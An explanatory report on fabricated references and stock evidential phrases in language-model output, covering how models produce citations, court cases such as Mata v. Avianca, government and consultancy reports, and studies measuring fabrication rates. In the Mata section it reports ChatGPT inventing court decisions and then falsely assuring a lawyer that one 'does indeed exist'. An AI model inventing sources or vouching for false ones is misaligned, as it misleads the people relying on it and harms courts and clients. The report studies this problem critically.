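# Fabricated citations and stock academic phrases in the output of language models

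## What counts as a fabricated citation, and what as a stock phrase?

People use language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for literature reviews, legal briefs and consultants' reports, where readers expect claims to have sources. Sometimes the source a model supplies does not exist, even though the authors, title, journal and page numbers look right. At other times the model writes a phrase such as "studies show" where a source should be.

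A *reference* is the bibliographic entry for a work: its authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), year and identifier (a code, such as a DOI, that leads to one publication). A *citation* is the use of a reference to support a statement, and either can be faulty when the other is not.

A writer might claim that about one in six citations in medical papers is inaccurate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 citations with the works cited, and found that 16.9% were inaccurate. The writer could support the claim in five ways.

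- With a correct reference to Baethge and Jergas. The reader looks up the title, opens the article and finds the figure in the abstract.
- With a *corrupted reference*, which points to a real work but has one or more details wrong: say, the same entry with the year changed to 2021 and an invented "M. Jansen" as second author. A search for the title still finds the article. To see the fault, the reader has to compare the entry with the publisher's record, field by field.
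- With a *fabricated reference*, which points to a work that does not exist: "L. Hartmann and D. Osei, 'Quotation errors in clinical journals: a ten-year audit', *Journal of Medical Referencing*, 14, 211–226, 2022". Everything in that entry is invented. A search finds nothing, but databases also miss plenty of real works. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, therefore went a step further when their searches failed: they opened the cited volume and looked at the cited pages.
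- With an *unsupported citation*, which points to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for. *Read before you cite!* by Simkin and Roychowdhury exists, and its title sounds apt, but it deals with misprints in references to a physics paper and has no figure for medicine. No database lookup will reveal this. Someone has to read the paper.
- With a *stock evidential phrase*, a formula that claims evidence without naming a source: "Studies show that about one citation in six is inaccurate." There is nothing to look up. The reader has to do the literature search that the writer skipped, and if it turns up nothing, the studies may still exist somewhere.

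The claim is equally true in all five cases, so we can't judge how well a statement is supported by whether it is true. Linguists use the word *evidential* for any expression that points to a source outside the text, from "according to Smith (2020)" to "research suggests".

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for these problems. Many write "hallucinated citation", after the general term for fluent but false output. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, use "ghost citation", and Bienz and colleagues prefer "mysterious" because they cannot prove where an entry came from. Researchers who study medical journals have long distinguished "citation errors", which are wrong details in the entry, from "quotation errors", which involve citing a source that does not support the claim.

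### Where a model's references come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. References are produced in the same way as any other text. If the text so far is "Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and Geoffrey", the next token is almost certain to be "Hinton", because the three wrote a 2015 article in *Nature* that a great many papers cite. For an obscure article, no continuation stands out like that, but the model still produces a surname, a title and page numbers. According to Xu and colleagues, a model asked for references combines author names, title words and venues that tend to occur together in a field, rather than looking the references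 up.

The probabilities come from training. A model is a network of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output. In *pre-training*, the first stage, the network predicts each next token in a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after errors. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. *Post-training* then turns the result into an assistant. Developers train the model further on sample answers, reward the kinds of answer that people prefer, and, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that pass an automatic check. Sometimes another language model, called a *judge model*, scores the answers. Researchers can also use a judge model to score or compare answers when they evaluate a finished system.

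The papers in the training text affect the model's weights, but training doesn't give the model a catalogue of publications to consult. A model on its own cites from memory in the sense that it has only its weights to draw on. *Retrieval* means giving the model documents found by a search. The surrounding software inserts them into the text that the model continues, so the model can copy a reference instead of reconstructing it. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) call citing from the weights parametric, because the weights are the model's parameters, and citing from retrieved documents non-parametric. In the 134 papers they surveyed, they counted 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on the weights.

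A model with access to a search engine can still rely on its memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and lead author of 931 existing papers and asked for the full entry, with web search switched on. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Accuracy per field was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which they interpret as a sign that the models relied heavily on memory. Search engines had not yet indexed many of the newest papers, which probably explains some of the gap. In the incorrect entries, either a single field was wrong or the authors, title and venue were all wrong together, as if the model had substituted a different paper.

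### One hundred invented references

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 bad references from 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The references came from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) describes how a tool scanned 4,841 papers and flagged every reference it could not find online.

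A detection tool's *recall* is the share of bad items that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad. Shmatko and colleagues put their tool's recall at 99%. Its precision is lower because it also flags archival and unpublished works that exist but do not appear online. Fortune (2026) reported that a member of the company's machine-learning team therefore checked every flagged reference by hand.

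The table gives Ansari's five classes, with an example of each from the flagged entries.

| Class | Number | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No part of the entry matches a real work | A journal article on deep learning for avatars, by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and false details stand side by side | "MuSR", a real paper, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
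| Identifier hijacking | 4 | The identifier works but leads to a different paper | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | Template text remains in the entry | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | The title suits the field, but no such work exists | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2" |

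Ansari concludes from the 66% that models invent whole entries by default and seldom damage real ones. The sample is too selective to support this, because GPTZero leaves out any error that a human could plausibly have made, which excludes most lightly corrupted references. The company also reports finding hundreds of cases but lists 100, thirteen of them from a single paper.

Ansari's other main result is that all 100 references had more than one fault. This is partly a result of the method, because Ansari, who coded the set alone, gave every reference both a main category and a second one, so none could have a single fault. But the pattern mostly holds without the coding. GPTZero repeatedly noted that neither the author nor the title matched anything, and often that the cited journal or proceedings contained no such article. Of the 66 references coded as total fabrications, 50 had a plausible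 title as their second fault. In the whole set, the second fault of 29 references was an identifier that belonged to another paper. A reader who clicks the link on one of those, sees a genuine article and checks no further will accept the reference.

Even "total" fabrication can be a matter of judgement. Ansari gives an entry titled "Mineclip", with Mehdi Azabou as first author, as an example of an invented work with a hijacked identifier. The researchers whose paper contained it later told GPTZero that something had gone wrong in generating the entry, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real 2021 paper whose first author is Azabou. That makes the entry a corrupted reference, though hardly anybody could have traced it to the real paper.

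GPTZero counts the "MuSR" entry as a hallucination, but other researchers use different rules. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, treated small errors in title or authorship as mistakes in a reference to a real work, so they would presumably have classified "MuSR" that way. They found substantive errors in the citations for 43% of the real works that GPT-3.5 cited and 24% of those that GPT-4 cited. Xu and colleagues' program compares only titles and accepts any that are at least 90% similar, so it would pass the entry as valid. A rate of "fabricated references" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

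### Errors before language models

Human authors have long made errors in their references. Wager and Middleton (2021), in *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals*, reviewed studies of reference accuracy and found that a median of 38% of references had wrong details and a median of 20% misreported the source. The wrong details are mostly mundane. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked 106 references in one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery and found errors in 29, most commonly misnamed co-authors.

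Unsupported citations are also an old problem, and they occur outside medicine too. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from high-impact journals against the cited works and found an error rate of 25%. The medical studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled had an error rate of 16.9%, which had not improved since the 1980s, and about half of the errors were serious. The individual studies vary so much that a new one could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. In one of their examples of a minor error, a paper cites "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. An example of a major error is a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cites sources that never mention the condition.

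Some of these errors spread because authors copied references from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury examined some 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper and found 196 misprints, of which only 45 were different. One wrong page number occurred 78 times. Two people will rarely mistype a four-digit page number in the same way, so nearly everyone who repeated a misprint must have copied it. If everyone who introduced one of the 45 distinct misprints had consulted the original, the share of "readers" among the citers would be 45/196, or 0.23. That is an upper bound, because people who copy also make new mistakes. A model in which each new citer either consults the original or copies from an earlier paper, and may add a misprint in both cases, gives 0.22, or 0.17 with a correction for the paper's finite history. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore estimate that only about 20% of citers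 read what they cite. They count anyone who took the entry from the original or from a trusted database as a reader, so the figure is better evidence of where citers got their references than of whether they read the paper.

References to works that do not exist predate language models. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and others, which nearly 400 publications in the Web of Science database cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Almost 90% of the citing works were conference papers, whose authors had probably filled in a template and forgotten to delete the sample entry. About forty were in established journals, where the made-up article was occasionally cited to support a statement about semiconductors or blood pressure.

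That was one invented work, copied hundreds of times. New inventions seem to have been rare. Bienz and colleagues found none in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences, and 38 untraceable or reworded titles in the 2025 proceedings. They also warn that an invented work, once published in a reference list, can enter Google Scholar's records, where an author who has never used a language model may find and cite it.

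"Studies show" is older still, and is often acceptable. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) wrote "Studies indicate" in the abstract without naming any, then analysed 28 of them in the paper. Their 2025 article includes the sentence "dozens of studies have confirmed this finding", with references. In both cases, the phrase summarises evidence that readers can identify from the article itself. Such phrases are a fault when no studies follow, or when the studies that follow are fewer or agree less than the wording suggests. A program that only counts the phrases cannot distinguish these uses.

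## Where have invented sources turned up outside science?

Courts keep the fullest records of invented sources. A lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to check the decisions the lawyer cites, and a judge who finds an invented one usually explains in writing what happened. Government reports, consultants' reports and news articles have no opposing side to check their sources, so catching invented ones has depended more on readers who happened to know they were false.

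### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers answered that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. They cited court decisions that seemed to support this, but six of those decisions did not exist.

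In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed how invented cases ended up in a court filing. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service and thought ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then asked for cases in which courts had held this. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of the invented cases.

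Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they could find did not support the argument. The judge could not find the missing decisions either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. The copies they submitted were also written by ChatGPT.

One of these texts, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", named three real judges as its panel. Its volume and page number belonged to a different decision, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not genuine. Its account of the case was also inconsistent, starting as a wrongful-death claim and turning into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Some of the decisions it cited did not exist, one was a real Supreme Court case with the wrong court, page and year, and several were real cases that had nothing to do with bankruptcy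 and time limits, the issues they were cited for.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the filing under penalty of perjury after checking it for style, without reading any of the cited decisions. Schwartz had looked for the full text of "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet. When he later asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist". Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely credited with an invented opinion. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply.

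### Corrected briefs with new faults

By 2026, judges were dealing with lawyers who knew they had filed false citations and then filed more. In one case, a Nevada lawsuit against brothels, lawyers from a campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), and a local firm represented the plaintiff. The technology blog Techdirt published long extracts from the judge's order in June 2026. The local lawyer had used AI on a motion to reconsider an earlier ruling. The defendant's lawyers pointed out that some of the cited sources and quotations did not exist. NCOSE's lawyers dismissed this as quibbling, and one later said at a hearing that they had not read the defendant's brief listing the errors.

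They eventually filed an amended motion. One of its central arguments was that a contract made under threat is void from the start. To support this, the motion still cited a case called "Cross", which does not exist, and a real case, "Marcum", which does not address the point. The plaintiff's new local lawyer then admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support the argument. The judge struck the filings, refused to reconsider, and ordered NCOSE and the local firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

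A correction can also replace an invented case with a real one that doesn't support the argument. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case in the federal appeals court for the western United States, the opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Neither exists, and the government's lawyers missed both. One of the asylum seekers' lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing. His colleague then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, real decisions with similar names. Neither supports the claim it was cited for. The colleague also changed "affidavits" to "corroboration" in one sentence, perhaps because *Lai* never mentions affidavits.

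The fabricated references had been replaced with real cases that did not support the claims they were cited for, which the judges could detect only by reading the cases. The judges also found "Eduardo", with the same volume and page number, in another brief from the same firm. They suspended both lawyers from practice before the court for six months, mainly for repeatedly denying that AI was involved. The clients were not harmed, because the court had already ruled in their favour.

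In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, filed a brief that cited at least thirteen nonexistent decisions and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. A lawyer for another defendant noticed and urged him to withdraw it. Feldman asked that lawyer more than once to check the replacement. When ordered to explain himself, he contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and falsely attributed to that decision a passage from a law firm's web article about the case. In August he filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla struck his client's filings and entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits.

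Other lawyers made more superficial corrections. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants found fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' filing within five days. According to *Chancery addresses AI hallucinations in court filings* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers then filed a "corrected" brief that removed the quotation marks but kept false statements of law. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who asked Claude to fix fabricated quotations his clerk had caught in a first draft, then filed the result without reading it. The filing contained seven quotations that were nonexistent or misrepresented, and the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

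### Governments, consultancies and news sites

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report that Deloitte's Australian branch had written for it, reviewing the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found more nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A revised version removed the false references and disclosed that the firm had used a GPT model from OpenAI. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

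In May 2025, a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of its references did not seem to exist. When they contacted some of the supposed authors, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her. The White House press secretary described the problem as "formatting issues", and the administration posted a corrected version. It did not say that anyone had used AI, but the Washington Post found that some of the web links contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds.

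Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. In one case, South Africa withdrew its draft policy on AI, which Techdirt reported in May 2026 was itself written by AI and contained fake citations. A month later, Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, wrote that KPMG's report was full of hallucinations and that GPTZero, the company behind the NeurIPS list, was warning of a rise in invented citations.

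In journalism, the invented source may be a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF "experts" within two months in spring 2026. Nobody answered when the EFF tried to contact the site, but it soon ran a story quoting the EFF's executive director, "Jared Cohen", whom the EFF had never employed. Such quotes are even harder for a reader to check than a false reference, because there is no volume to open and only the EFF can say with certainty who works there.

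### Admitted, established or inferred

An invented source does not prove that a language model was involved, because the phantom article reported by Harzing and Kroonenberg is older than ChatGPT. The evidence that AI was used in these cases varies in strength, from an admission to a guess.

Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT, the Delaware lawyers acknowledged that they had not verified AI output, and Deloitte disclosed which model it had used. In other cases, judges determined that lawyers had used AI. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, concluded that a lawyer had drafted most or all of a reply brief with AI and ordered her to pay $2,500. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found clear and convincing evidence that a government lawyer had drafted a brief with AI and failed to check it, and publicly reprimanded him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's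 Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes Failla calling Feldman's filings AI-generated, although he had admitted only to using research tools with some AI functions.

The lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* first denied using AI but finally conceded that their staff "more likely than not" had. For the American health report, the evidence of AI use is the tag in the links. For News-USA Today, the only evidence is the kind of error, and the EFF left open whether the site used AI at all. The evidence is also indirect in a British case, where a crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

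Courts often leave open whether a machine invented a false citation, because their rules apply either way. The Ninth Circuit's judges wrote that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, whether a machine or the lawyers themselves invented it.

### Who was supposed to check

In nearly every court case, somebody had a clear duty to check the citations but relied on somebody else. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. The asylum lawyers left the legal argument to unlicensed law graduates and did not normally check their citations. Their firm had banned AI and told the graduates to verify everything, but the lawyers had no procedure for finding out whether anyone complied. NCOSE had six lawyers on the Nevada case, and at least some of them were supposed to double-check the local lawyer's citations. Feldman tried to get the lawyer who had caught him to do the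 checking.

Most of the people who noticed the inventions had no part in producing the documents. Opposing lawyers caught the false cases in New York, Nevada and Delaware. Elsewhere, people often relied on personal knowledge. Rudge knew the professor's work, Keyes knew what she had written, and the EFF knew its own staff. An invented book could have stayed in Deloitte's report if no reader had known the supposed author.

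### What the largest collection counts

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains the largest public list of court cases about AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the entries are decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most concern false citations, but the list also includes other AI-generated arguments and some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

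Few of the American entries in the list record a punished lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October, when it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries, and 587 involved a lawyer. Of those 587, 116 recorded a professional sanction. AI use is often an inference, since 466 of the 587 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

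New cases appear to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but part of the drop is probably due to a delay in adding cases to his list. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the current total for earlier years. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will presumably find more from the recent quarters too.

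The kind of error may be changing too. The Ninth Circuit's judges noted that newer models invent fewer cases but still often misstate real ones, and that lawyers and judges are less likely to notice the misstatements. If misstated cases replace invented ones, the number of bad citations that people catch will fall faster than the total number.

Charlotin thinks that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, but the list can't show whether he is. Calculating a rate would require the number of false citations that courts received, including those nobody noticed, and the number of filings that people wrote with AI. Nobody has either figure. To estimate a rate, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that no opponent had questioned. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because Charlotin finds American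 cases more easily than others. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October, and the gap between that and the American total partly reflects how accessible the two countries' court records are.

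## How often do models invent references when asked for sources?

Published rates of invented references range from 7% to 95%. Models differ a great deal, but so do researchers' requests and their rules for deciding whether a work exists. Two of the largest studies tested the same DeepSeek model, and the rate in one was twice the rate in the other.

### Student essays in 2023

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 questions in April 2023. The questions covered topics that first-year students at American universities write about, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Each *prompt*, the text given to a model, asked for a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder searched for each of the 636 resulting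 references in databases, library catalogues and publishers' sites, and browsed the journal issue itself before concluding that an article did not exist. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 references and 18% of GPT-4's 414 were fabricated.

Most of the improvement came from journal articles, where the fabricated share fell from 73% to 18%. The share for book chapters was 70% with both models, though they cited only 33 chapters between them. Nearly all the invented articles were attributed to real journals. One GPT-3.5 answer included a note that its entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

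Walters and Wilder also reviewed six earlier studies, which together found that 51% of 732 references were fabricated. The rates in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%, though the 94% came from a sample of 18 references. Papers published in 2026 still quote the 55% and 18% figures, but both figures are for models that OpenAI replaced long ago.

### Ten models in four fields

A much larger 2026 audit tested ten models without web search. Its prompts covered 101 topics in AI, biomedicine, climate science and structural engineering. For each topic, one prompt asked for the most important and influential papers and another for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The author ran every prompt three times and instructed the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. A program compared the resulting 69,557 references with the records in three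 databases, gave each a similarity score, and counted those that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

By that rule, 41.7% of all the references failed, and the rate ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger model did better in both families where the audit included two sizes. GPT-5-mini had a lower rate than GPT-5-nano (23.3%), and Llama 4 Maverick (33.5%) had a lower rate than Llama 4 Scout (49.4%). Newer models didn't always do better than older ones. GPT-5-mini had a quarter of the rate of its predecessor GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). The rate also varied by field, with 26.6% of references failing in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering.

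The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as the others did to identical prompts, which may partly explain their lower fabrication rates. A model that lists only a few famous papers will have a lower rate than one that goes on to cite obscure ones, even if both are equally accurate on the same papers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5 gave fewer references than six of the other models and still had the highest rate.

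The share of the 41.7% that counts as invented depends heavily on the cut-off. More than half of the failed references (58.3%) scored between 65 and 79, a band that the audit labels "probable real". If these count as real, the overall rate drops to 17.4%, and the rates for individual models range from 9.3% to 23.8%. Only 2.5% of all references scored so low that they resembled nothing in the databases. The audit concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom make up new ones.

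A similarity score can't establish that a reference is real. Titles in the same field share many words, so a made-up title will nearly always look something like a real one. The audit's own quality check also counts against the "probable real" label. Only 8 of the 75 references it checked from those classed as hallucinated turned out to be real. If the 75 were a random sample, about 44 came from the "probable real" band, so most of those 44 were not real.

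The same check implies that the headline rates are somewhat too high. The audit describes them as "conservative upper bounds". They may well be upper bounds, but "conservative" usually means that the true figure is likely to be worse, which is not the case here. Removing 8 in every 75 references counted as hallucinated lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to about 37%, though with a sample of only 75, anything from 34% to 39% would be plausible. This assumes that the program did not also accept invented references that resembled real ones.

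### A gap that does not add up

The audit reports that 74.1% of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent work, and 55.0% when it asked for influential work. But the overall rate for all ten models is 41.7%, and no single model's overall rate exceeds 56.8%. If every reference had come from one of the two requests, the overall rate for the ten models would lie between 55.0% and 74.1%, not below both. The reported test statistic is also only about a third of what a gap of 19.1 percentage points across all 69,557 references would give.

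The two request rates must therefore cover a different set of references from the model rates. Perhaps the comparison of requests counted each title once. Models often repeat famous papers but seldom repeat invented ones, so removing repeats would raise the invented share. Or the models' totals may include a separate part of the experiment, left out of the comparison of requests, in which models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. Those papers presumably all exist, so including them would lower the model rates, and the rates for citing from memory would be higher than the headline range of 11.4% to 56.8%. That difference would more than offset the correction from the 8 real references.

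The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent work. An obvious reason is that a paper from 2025 may have come out after the training text was collected or appear in it only once or twice.

### Thirteen models in forty fields

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models across 40 fields of computer science. They asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references per prompt, in a fixed machine-readable format. Of the 375,440 references they requested, they obtained 331,809 that a program could read. They classified 50.29% of these as invalid because no sufficiently similar title turned up in the databases or on the web. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and found that 392 were correctly classified. All 400 of the valid references they checked existed.

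Fabrication rates ran from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Claude Sonnet 4 was at 21.84%, GPT-5 at 50.92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.47%. Four of the five highest rates came from fairly small models, and the fifth came from Grok 4 Fast, at 79.98%. The often-quoted 95% is therefore weak evidence about the assistants that most researchers use.

The average rate across the models was 28.80% in computational linguistics and 80.19% in digital libraries. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the "other" computer science category. Some results for a single model and field are oddities of the set-up. For example, Grok's rate in artificial intelligence was 100%, and Xu and colleagues found that it had assembled most of those references from the example papers in the prompt.

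Here too, references with recent dates were more often invented. Of the references dated 2000, 27.61% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Models also make up the dates of invented references, so these figures show that they tend to put recent years on made-up papers. The figures don't measure how often a model would fail if asked for a particular paper from 2025.

### One model, several rates

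Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the audit's rates at its normal and looser cut-offs, next to those of Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Audit, cut-off 80 | Audit, cut-off 65 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |

DeepSeek did worse in the audit than in the benchmark, while Maverick did better, so the differences can't be explained by just one study being stricter. Which model is better also depends on the cut-off. Rankings of models by citation accuracy therefore change about as easily as the rates do.

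Differences between fields probably explain part of this. Only one of the audit's four fields is close to computer science, and DeepSeek's rate varied by a factor of twenty from one field to another. Fabrication can also vary within a field. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and found that fabrication depended on how well known the topic was. GPT-4o also gave a wrong DOI for 51 of the 141 real journal articles it cited.

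The form of the request is likely to matter as much. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in the audit, while the larger GPT-5 invented half its references in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, although larger models usually do better. Models in the audit could list fewer than the eight papers requested. The benchmark required an exact number, so a model that could recall only six relevant papers had to produce at least four more. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, but they did not test requests without a fixed number. They describe their rates as a controlled baseline, and people drafting an argument rarely ask for thirty references at once.

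The results also depend on the rule for what counts as an existing reference. Xu and colleagues compare titles, for example, so a real paper with a badly reworded title does not count. Stricter rules can make newer models look worse than older ones. Walters and Wilder's figures imply that about 62% of GPT-4's references in 2023 were both real and free of substantive errors. Two studies from 2026 found that around 50% of newer models' references were correct, but one required seven details of each entry to match and the other required nine.

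### When the model can search

Few researchers have tested the same model with search on and off, so there is little direct evidence that search keeps models from inventing references, although it should make doing so unnecessary.

Xu and colleagues switched on search and step-by-step reasoning at the same time. The average rate of invented references rose from 52.65% to 54.78%. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.54% to 58.97%, while nine of the 13 models changed by less than one percentage point. It would be odd for working search to make so little difference to so many models, and Xu and colleagues caution that the third-party service they used may not have turned on the developers' full search systems. The result is weak evidence that search doesn't help, and better evidence that turning on a setting labelled "search" doesn't guarantee an improvement.

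In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary paid product in February and March 2026. Five medical students each asked it 70 questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons and requested supporting references. ChatGPT could decide when to use search. Of the 2,736 references, 195 (7.13%) were fabricated. That figure may include some real works, because the students also counted a study as fabricated if PubMed, the main medical database, did not index it. At least half of the 350 answers contained no fabricated references. Of all the references, 49.34% matched PubMed in all seven details, and only 28 answers consisted entirely of such references.

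Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison with search off, so it is unclear whether search explains the 7% rate. They cite an earlier test in which McCavitt and colleagues found almost the same rate, 7.9%, for GPT-4o mini on questions about hip fractures. The ten-model audit found a rate of 45.3% for GPT-4o mini. Well-studied clinical questions may be easy ones, and the counting rules again differ.

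The study by Rao and Callison-Burch shows more clearly what goes wrong when a model does search. They had three models with web search write bibliographic entries for 931 named papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Because all the papers exist, the study measures errors in real references and can't give a rate for invented ones. In each subject, they chose highly cited papers, papers with hardly any citations, and papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too recent for the models' training. They then scored nine fields, such as year, volume and DOI, in each of the 2,793 entries.

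Rao and Callison-Burch found that 83.6% of the fields they could score were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from another paper. Most errors were omissions, and an entry without an issue number is incomplete rather than false. Two-thirds of the entries with errors had only one or two. Only 14 entries had three or more fields from a different paper. The scoring of author fields was lenient because it checked only the first author's surname. Requiring all the surnames lowered the share of correct author fields from 90.7% to 79.6%.

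For the newest papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the fields right, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. All three ran searches for more than 97% of these papers, so few of the errors came from skipped searches.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a remedy, a short program called clibib. Given an identifier such as a DOI, it fetches the publisher's record without involving a model. They tried it in two arrangements:

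- **One step.** GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models also spoiled 4.8% of the fields that had been right before.
- **Two steps.** Each model first wrote its entry as usual. Separate software then ran clibib, and the model revised its entry against the record. Across all three models, correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision spoiled only 0.8% of the correct fields.

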